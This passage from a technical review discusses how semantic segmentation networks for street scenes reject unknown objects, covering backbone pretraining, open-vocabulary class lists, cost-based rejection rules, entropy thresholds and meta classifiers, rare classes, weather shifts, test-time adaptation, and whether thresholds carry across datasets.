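If the list of training classes limits what a network learns, broader training should improve rejection even when accuracy on those classes stays the same. The best evidence on this for street scenes comes from *A Likelihood Ratio-Based Approach to Segmenting Unknown Objects*, which compares three pretrained backbones with the same unknown estimation module (UEM), a small add-on that leaves the segmentation network frozen. The middle AP column uses a score from the segmentation network alone, before any outlier training.

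| Backbone | Pretraining | Cityscapes mIoU | RoadAnomaly AP, no outliers | RoadAnomaly AP / FPR95, with UEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-B | Labelled images | 81.6 | 32.34 | 65.42 / 27.96% |
| CLIP | Images with captions | 77.8 | 50.71 | 87.84 / 10.81% |
| DINOv2 | Unlabelled images | 82.8 | 64.77 | 92.86 / 8.95% |

Closed-set accuracy does not determine how well these models reject unknown objects. CLIP has the lowest mIoU, 3.8 points below Swin's, yet its AP with UEM is 22 points higher than Swin's. DINOv2 and Swin differ by only 1.2 points of mIoU but by 27 points of AP. The models rank in the same order without outlier training, so that training doesn't explain the ranking. The paper attributes the stronger results of CLIP and DINOv2 to their larger and more diverse pretraining data.

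That is plausible, but the backbones also differ in architecture and pretraining method. A cleaner test would pretrain the same backbone with the same method twice, once on a narrow collection and once on a broad one. The rest of the network also matters a great deal. Nayal and colleagues trained a Mask2Former with a Swin-B backbone and no outlier data, and it reached an AP of 78.45 on RoadAnomaly, well above DINOv2's 64.77 in the table.

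A broad backbone does not improve every method either. When the UEM researchers used the "rejected by all" (RbA) score on their DINOv2 network instead of the original Mask2Former, AP on RoadAnomaly rose from 85.42 to 89.37. But FPR95 also rose, from 6.92% to 10.96%, and AP on the Fishyscapes version of LostAndFound fell from 70.81 to 49.78. They suspect that RbA needs the yes-or-no behaviour of Mask2Former's queries, which their per-pixel network lacks. This resembles the result for ResNet-50, where a score's success depended heavily on the network it was paired with.

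### What still counts as unknown

Broad pretraining makes these comparisons harder to interpret. A sofa is unknown to a Cityscapes network because it isn't one of the labelled classes, but a backbone trained on internet images has almost certainly processed thousands of sofas. In the ImageNet comparison by Vaze and colleagues, one network, a vision transformer, departed from the general trend, and they pointed out that its pretraining had included categories from the "unknown" sets. For later tests on birds, cars and aircraft, they used a network pretrained on pictures of places instead of ImageNet. Krumpl and colleagues also restricted pretraining, by using models trained only on ImageNet.

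Using a backbone that has seen sofas is fair if the car only has to reject objects outside its list of known classes. Testing whether the system would notice something truly new would require removing whole categories from the pretraining images, which is expensive, or photographing objects that didn't exist when those images were collected. Ordinary objects also remain difficult, even for large models. With the largest DINOv2 model that Li and colleagues tested, the linear classifier trained on both known and unknown pictures still had an error of more than 5% on a difficult set.

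### Adding more names to the list

Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues (2024) point out in *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models* that an open-vocabulary model still picks its answer from a finite list of classes. The user supplies this list as text and can add a word such as "sofa", but the list remains finite.

One study gave six models, including CLIP, each ImageNet picture twice, once with all 1,000 class names and once with the correct name removed. In the second case, the model should reject the picture. At a threshold that keeps 95% of correct labels, the study's figures imply that CLIP still accepts about 71% of the pictures whose correct class name is missing, and that LanguageBind, the most accurate of the six, accepts about 53%.

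These results partly support the hope that better accuracy on known classes brings better rejection. The correlation between accuracy and AUROC across the six models is 0.82. The test excludes pictures that the models mislabelled in the first round, so the correlation can't come from confusing mistakes with unknown objects. But six models that differ in size and training data are weak evidence, and even the best of them wrongly accepts half of all unknown pictures.

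Listing every object in the dictionary doesn't work either. Miller and colleagues found that longer lists made both labelling and rejection worse. *Revisit the Open Nature of Open Vocabulary Semantic Segmentation* (Huang, Hu and Jiao, 2025) reports a similar drop in segmentation accuracy, especially when a list contains near-synonyms such as "sofa" and "couch". Part of that drop comes from the scoring, which marks "couch" wrong if the annotator wrote "sofa". Synonyms could also cause false rejections. If a model divides its probability equally between the two words, neither can exceed 0.5, and a softmax threshold may reject a sofa that the model recognises. Huang and colleagues found that reducing such ambiguities during training and use improved the models.

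High scores for open-vocabulary segmentation may also reveal little about how well a model handles unfamiliar objects. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Stepping Out of Similar Semantic Space for Open-Vocabulary Segmentation*, found that the existing test sets closely resemble the training data in meaning and share many of its categories. They built a benchmark, OpenBench, from concepts further from the training classes. OpenBench still supplies the name of each object to be segmented, so it doesn't test how a model would handle the objects a car meets that nobody thought to name.

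## How many known pixels to reject and which classes lose most

With any network and class list, someone still has to set the threshold, which determines how much of the road and how many cyclists the system wrongly rejects as unknown. Most papers avoid this decision by reporting FPR95, the share of known pixels rejected when the threshold is set to catch 95% of unknown pixels. The 95% figure is a convention and isn't based on how much harm a missed crate or a false alarm would do.

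### Putting a price on each mistake

Chow's rule (1970) determines when a classifier should reject an input if all inputs belong to known classes. In an example from *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), the penalty is 1 for a wrong label and 0.2 for a rejection, so the classifier should give a label only when it is more than 80% likely to be correct. *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection* (Franc, Prusa and Paplham, 2023) extended the rule to inputs that may belong to no known class.

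For a single pixel, let q be the probability that it is unknown, and r the probability that its label is wrong if it is known. A wrong label on a known pixel costs 1, rejecting a known pixel costs c, and labelling an unknown pixel costs m. Correctly rejecting an unknown pixel costs nothing here, though Franc and colleagues allow for a cost. The expected costs are

labelling: (1 − q) · r + q · m

rejecting: (1 − q) · c

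The system should reject the pixel when labelling costs more. Dividing both sides by 1 − q gives

r + m · q/(1 − q) > c

The odds q/(1 − q) depend on how common unknown pixels are and on what this pixel looks like. If π is the share of unknown pixels, and g is how many times likelier the pixel's appearance is among unknown pixels than among known ones, the rule becomes

r + m · π/(1 − π) · g > c

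When there are no unknown pixels, π is zero and only Chow's rule, r > c, remains.

Suppose a damp patch of road is in a place where 1% of pixels are unknown. If its appearance is five times as likely among unknown pixels as among known ones, g is 5 and the probability that it is unknown is just under 5%. In this example, r is 0.05 and c is 0.2.

- If labelling an unknown pixel costs 1, or five times as much as a false rejection, the left side is 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.10, and the pixel keeps its label.
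- If it costs 10, or fifty times as much, the left side is 0.05 + 0.51 = 0.56, and the system should reject the pixel.

The decision changes at a cost ratio of about 15, although the network's output stays the same. At a ratio of 50, rejection is correct even though about 20 of every 21 such pixels are ordinary road. A large number of false alarms alone therefore doesn't show that the threshold is badly set.

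Franc and colleagues acknowledge that the costs are hard to set because they often come in different units. Street scenes add another difficulty because errors are counted in pixels, but a car has to avoid whole objects. Missing 30 pixels at the edge of a sofa hardly matters if the system rejects the other 5,000, but a distant crate may be only 30 pixels in total.

The rule also needs r and g separately, and a network's class probabilities give only r. *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues, 2023) derived a rule of the same form and showed that softmax confidence can be a very poor substitute. Suppose one pixel has a 10% chance of being unknown and a 30% chance of belonging to each of three known classes, while another has a 70% chance of being unknown and a 10% chance for each class. If only the known classes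 are considered, each has a probability of one third for both pixels, so a softmax threshold must treat the two pixels the same.

Estimating g requires some idea of what unknown objects look like. Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024), in *SCOD*, proved that no method that learns only from known data can reliably approach the best rule for every possible kind of unknown input, because the same training images are compatible with unknown objects of any appearance. This supports outlier exposure, although a network trained with objects pasted from COCO learns only what COCO objects look like. Franc and colleagues propose learning from unlabelled inputs recorded during use, which for a car would mean many hours of driving with very few unknown pixels.

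### Why some loss is unavoidable

Even a detector that uses the exact g has to reject known pixels that look like unknown ones. The 2023 paper by Franc and colleagues has a toy problem with one measurement and three known classes. The classes are normally distributed with means of −1, 1 and 3, each with a variance of 1, and make up 30%, 30% and 40% of known inputs. Unknown inputs have a mean of 3 and a variance of 0.2, so they lie in the middle of the largest class.

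The best possible rule for catching 95% of these unknown inputs rejects every value between about 2.2 and 3.9. That range contains 62% of the class centred on 3, 12% of the class centred on 1, and almost none of the class centred on −1. The rule therefore rejects about 28% of known inputs, and nearly nine-tenths of those come from the class centred on 3, which the unknown inputs resemble. More training data would not help, because the calculation already assumes perfect knowledge of the distributions. Reducing the loss would require another measurement that distinguishes that class from the unknown inputs.

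The same example shows that detecting unknown inputs well does not ensure accuracy on the known inputs a model accepts. Franc and colleagues required each method to accept at least 70% of known inputs and at most 20% of unknown ones. Thresholding g alone and the best combination of r and g both had an area under the ROC curve of 0.88, but the first mislabeled 15.7% of the known inputs it accepted and the second 13.3%.

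### Lowering the entropy threshold

In the tests by Chan and colleagues, mIoU changed by at most one percentage point at entropy thresholds down to 0.3. At a threshold of 0.2, it fell by 5 points for the original network and 3 points for the retrained one.

The way entropy is calculated may explain why the drop is so sudden. With 19 classes, a pixel whose probability is split between only two of them has a normalised entropy of at most log 2 / log 19 = 0.235, which it reaches when the split is even. A threshold of 0.3 therefore rejects none of these pixels, while a threshold of 0.2 rejects those with a split more even than about 72 to 28. Pixels along the border between road and sidewalk often have such splits, so class boundaries probably account for much of the loss. A map of the rejected pixels would show whether they do.

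Rejecting boundary pixels avoids some labeling errors. When the probabilities are evenly split between two classes, the label is wrong half the time, and Chow's rule with c = 0.2 rejects such pixels. The "rejected by all" score instead treats them as safely known. A planner that needs the exact line of the curb would probably work better with the labels kept, even though some are wrong.

### Meta classification

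A low threshold catches more objects but also produces thousands of false detections. Chan and colleagues remove most of these with a meta classifier, a small model that judges whether each detection is real:

1. The system groups neighbouring pixels whose entropy reaches the threshold into segments.
2. For each segment it computes 83 numbers. They include the mean and variance of the entropy, the segment's size and position, the classes around it, and how much of it is interior rather than edge.
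3. A logistic regression, which is a weighted sum converted to a probability, estimates whether the segment overlaps a real unknown object.
4. If the answer is no, the system discards the detection and the pixels keep their ordinary labels.

The shape measurements probably help with class boundaries, since a thin strip along a curb has almost no interior. The table gives false detections and missed objects on the 1,203 LostAndFound test images.

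| Entropy threshold | Original network, false / missed | Original with meta classifier | Retrained network | Retrained with meta classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 19,456 / 136 | 454 / 307 | 17,000 / 127 | 271 / 303 |
| 0.3 | 7,349 / 218 | 412 / 302 | 8,068 / 191 | 290 / 308 |
| 0.5 | 809 / 662 | 94 / 686 | 1,215 / 415 | 145 / 447 |
| 0.6 | 158 / 1,084 | 26 / 1,093 | 327 / 613 | 49 / 619 |

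At a threshold of 0.3, the meta classifier cut the retrained network's false detections from 8,068 to 290, while missed objects rose from 191 to 308. It removed about 66 false detections for each extra object missed, which is a good trade unless a miss is more than 66 times as bad as a false detection. Raising the threshold to 0.6 without the meta classifier was clearly worse, as the same network had 327 false detections and missed 613 objects. At 0.3, the meta classifier also reduced the share of road pixels wrongly rejected from 0.30% to 0.06%.

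Chan and colleagues compare their 598 total errors with 1,242 for the original network at a threshold of 0.6, a reduction of 52%. (They list an F1 score of 0.69 for that baseline, but its error counts give about 0.49.) With meta classification, the original network made only 714 errors at a threshold of 0.3, so most of the object-level improvement was available without retraining the network or changing the predicted labels.

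These results may overstate performance in a new city. Chan and colleagues tested each segment with a classifier trained on all the other LostAndFound segments, many of which show the same streets and obstacles. They also counted an object as found if a detection overlapped it by at least one pixel.

### Rare classes

Hölle and colleagues argue that detectors based on the segmentation network's own uncertainty often reject rare known classes, such as bicycles. The network's uncertainty is high for bicycles because it was trained on few of them, and high for unknown objects such as sofas because it was trained on none, so a single uncertainty score can't separate the two.

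Under the cost rule, better training would probably not remove the problem completely. The denominator of g is how often a pixel's appearance occurs among all known pixels, which depends on how common its class is. Suppose road makes up 30% of known pixels and bicycles 0.3%. If a road pixel and a bicycle pixel are equally typical of their classes and equally likely to occur in an unknown object, the bicycle pixel's g is 100 times the road pixel's, say 3.3 against 0.033. With π at 1% and m at 10, the term containing g is about 0.33 for the bicycle pixel and 0.003 for the road pixel. If both labels are otherwise certain and c is 0.2, the best decision is to reject the bicycle pixel and keep the road pixel.

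A rule that minimises the average penalty per pixel will give up accuracy on bicycles, because bicycle pixels are too few to affect the average much. This would lower mIoU considerably, because mIoU gives every class equal weight.

A developer can change which classes lose most by giving each class its own penalty for rejection, though it isn't obvious which classes should get the highest penalty. If a car marks a cyclist as unknown, it will presumably still brake, but it may fail to predict that the cyclist is about to turn. Marking the road as unknown may make the car brake when nothing is in the way.

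Hölle and colleagues' evidential score, which stays near 1 when evidence is scarce, only partly solves the problem. A road pixel with strong evidence for "known" scores far below 1, so the bicycle still scores higher than the road, and any threshold below 1 rejects it. The method reduced false alarms overall, but Hölle and colleagues don't break them down by class, so the expected benefit for rare classes hasn't been measured.

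### Familiar objects in unfamiliar conditions

Common classes can also look unknown when their appearance changes. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a model trained on daytime images and used at night. Researchers call this a covariate shift, because the classes are the same but look different. A sofa on the road is a semantic shift, because its class is new to the model. A detector should reject the sofa's pixels, but it should not reject pixels of known classes just because the image is dark.

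Some tests reward detectors for treating ordinary scenes as unfamiliar. *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (2025) scores detectors on how well they flag Indian street scenes, and a nearest-neighbour method reaches an area under the ROC curve of 99.76%. The method's score could indicate that a car has left the conditions it was trained for, but using it to decide which pixels to reject would reject much of an ordinary Indian street.

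*Generalize or Detect?* found that training a network to reject unknown objects tends to make it worse at coping with new conditions, and vice versa. Networks trained for rejection gave high anomaly scores to cars in unusual colours and pedestrians in unusual clothes, while those trained for new conditions often missed unknown objects. The paper measured both effects on ACDC-POC, which has 200 images of fog, rain, snow and night with artificially inserted objects, and on MUAD, a simulated dataset. All the networks in the table use DeepLabv3+.

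| Training | ACDC-POC, mIoU / FPR95 | MUAD, mIoU / FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 46.89 / 55.50% | 29.47 / 72.78% |
| Altered colours and blur | 48.60 / 72.79% | 29.42 / 81.08% |
| PEBAL | 45.59 / 14.35% | 29.08 / 47.56% |
| RPL | 46.35 / 1.20% | 29.86 / 24.45% |
| The paper's method | 54.12 / 1.01% | 31.33 / 18.74% |

Altering colours and adding blur during training raised mIoU on ACDC-POC by 1.7 points but also raised false alarms by 17 points. PEBAL greatly reduced false alarms, and its mIoU was 1.3 points below that of ordinary training. RPL leaves its segmentation network frozen but was also half a point below ordinary training, so the starting networks evidently differed. PEBAL's lower score is therefore weak evidence that it harms mIoU.

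The paper's method generates training images that contain both kinds of shift. It pastes the outline of an unknown object into a Cityscapes label map, then an image generator draws a new street scene from the map and a text prompt that sets the place, time and weather. The unknown object gets the same lighting as its surroundings, and the ordinary cars get new colours and shapes. The training loss trains the model to score unknown pixels higher than known ones in both the original and the generated images, and penalises it for scoring known pixels higher in the generated version than in the original.

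On ACDC-POC, this raised mIoU by 7.2 points over ordinary training, while FPR95 fell to 1.01%. The inserted objects in that dataset may be unusually easy to detect, since RPL has an FPR95 of 1.20% there but 17.74% on the real photographs of RoadAnomaly. The mIoU gain does not depend on the inserted objects, so it is stronger evidence than the low FPR95 that known classes need not lose accuracy.

### Adapting the network to each image

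Another approach is to adjust the network while the car is driving. *ATTA* (Gao, Yan and He, 2023) first tested the effect of changed conditions by adding random smog, colour changes and blur to the Fishyscapes images with pasted objects. PEBAL's FPR95 rose from 1.52% to 97.17%, and its mIoU on known classes fell from 87.52 to 58.83. Smog did most of the harm to detection. With smog alone, the area under the ROC curve was 48.37%, slightly worse than chance, whereas blur alone raised FPR95 only to 2.07%.

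Anomaly-aware test-time adaptation (ATTA) uses no labels for the new images. It first adjusts the network's batch normalisation layers, which rescale features using means and variances stored from training. ATTA compares these with the current image's statistics to estimate the probability that conditions have changed. It then averages the two sets of values, weighting the current image's by that probability and the stored ones by the remainder. If a feature averaged 2 in training and averages 5 in a foggy image, and the estimated probability is 0.9, the layer uses a mean of 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 2 = 4.7.

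ATTA then fits two bell curves to the image's anomaly scores, one for known pixels and one for unknown pixels, and uses the point where they cross to convert each score into a probability of being unknown. It treats pixels with a probability below 0.3 as known and those above 0.6 as unknown, and ignores the rest. One training step on the final classification block makes the network more confident about both groups. ATTA resets the weights to their original values before the next image.

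On the corrupted images, ATTA raised PEBAL's mIoU from 58.83 to 85.64 and lowered its FPR95 from 97.17% to 2.94%. On the clean images, mIoU barely changed, at 87.44. Always using the current image's statistics gave an mIoU of 84.02 on the corrupted images but lowered it by 2.6 points on the clean ones, so it helps to estimate first whether conditions have changed.

The size of the recovery may be overstated, because Gao and colleagues chose ATTA's settings on these same corrupted images and used the Nvidia network, which had probably trained on the Cityscapes validation images they were made from. Results on real photographs are more modest but still good. On RoadAnomaly, FPR95 fell from 44.58% to 33.59%, and AP rose from 45.10 to 59.05. On the small obstacles of SegmentMeIfYouCan, AP rose from 5.0 to 76.5, which suggests that PEBAL had failed there largely because of unfamiliar road surfaces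 and lighting, not the size of the obstacles.

ATTA increased the time per image from 1.2 to 2.7 seconds on the researchers' hardware. Most of its gain on RoadAnomaly came from the normalisation step, which many transformer backbones, including DINOv2, can't use because they have no batch normalisation layers. The two bell curves could also cause trouble when an image has no unknown objects. The curve meant for those objects may fit bicycles or class boundaries instead, and the training step would then make the network more confident that these are unknown. Most images from a real drive contain no unknown objects, whereas nearly all the test images contain at least one.

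### Whether a threshold carries over

A car needs a threshold before it meets an unknown object, and FPR95 doesn't show whether a fixed threshold will work. Computing FPR95 means choosing a new threshold for each dataset, using labels that a car wouldn't have. Hölle and colleagues' FPR95 ranges from 0.19% to 5.82% on five datasets, but each figure was computed with a different threshold.

Chan and colleagues' entropy figures provide a more direct test. After retraining, the network's median entropy on unknown pixels was 0.59 on LostAndFound and 0.87 on Fishyscapes. A threshold of 0.7 would therefore catch more than three-quarters of the unknown pixels on Fishyscapes but fewer than half on LostAndFound. PEBAL's result on corrupted images is worse. Any threshold that caught 95% of unknown pixels would also reject about 97% of known ones, so choosing a different threshold would not have solved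 the problem.

Even if the scores stayed the same, the best threshold would change with the share of unknown pixels, π. For fixed costs, the cost rule rejects a pixel when g exceeds a multiple of (1 − π)/π. Unknown objects cover about 14% of the pixels in one SegmentMeIfYouCan track and 0.3% in the other, so the best threshold on g is about 54 times higher in the second. Unknown objects are presumably even rarer on an ordinary drive, so a threshold tuned on either track would reject too many pixels there.

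*SCOD* avoids this problem by having the developer fix the minimum share of known inputs that the system must accept, so the best rule no longer depends on π. Franc and colleagues chose this formulation partly because π is unknown in practice and often changes. The ISSU benchmark follows the same principle by setting its threshold at 5% false rejection. A developer could update such a threshold from recent ordinary driving, where almost every pixel is known, without collecting examples of unknown objects. Updating it in fog would keep the number of false alarms steady, but the system might catch fewer unknown objects.

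A single limit on the share of known pixels rejected can still allow large losses in rare classes. If bicycles make up 0.3% of known pixels, a system could reject every bicycle pixel and stay within a 1% limit. A separate threshold for each predicted class, set to reject at most 1% of the known pixels with that label, would prevent this. But the threshold for "bicycle" would have to be lenient, so an overturned shopping cart that the network misclassifies as a bicycle would be more likely to keep that label.
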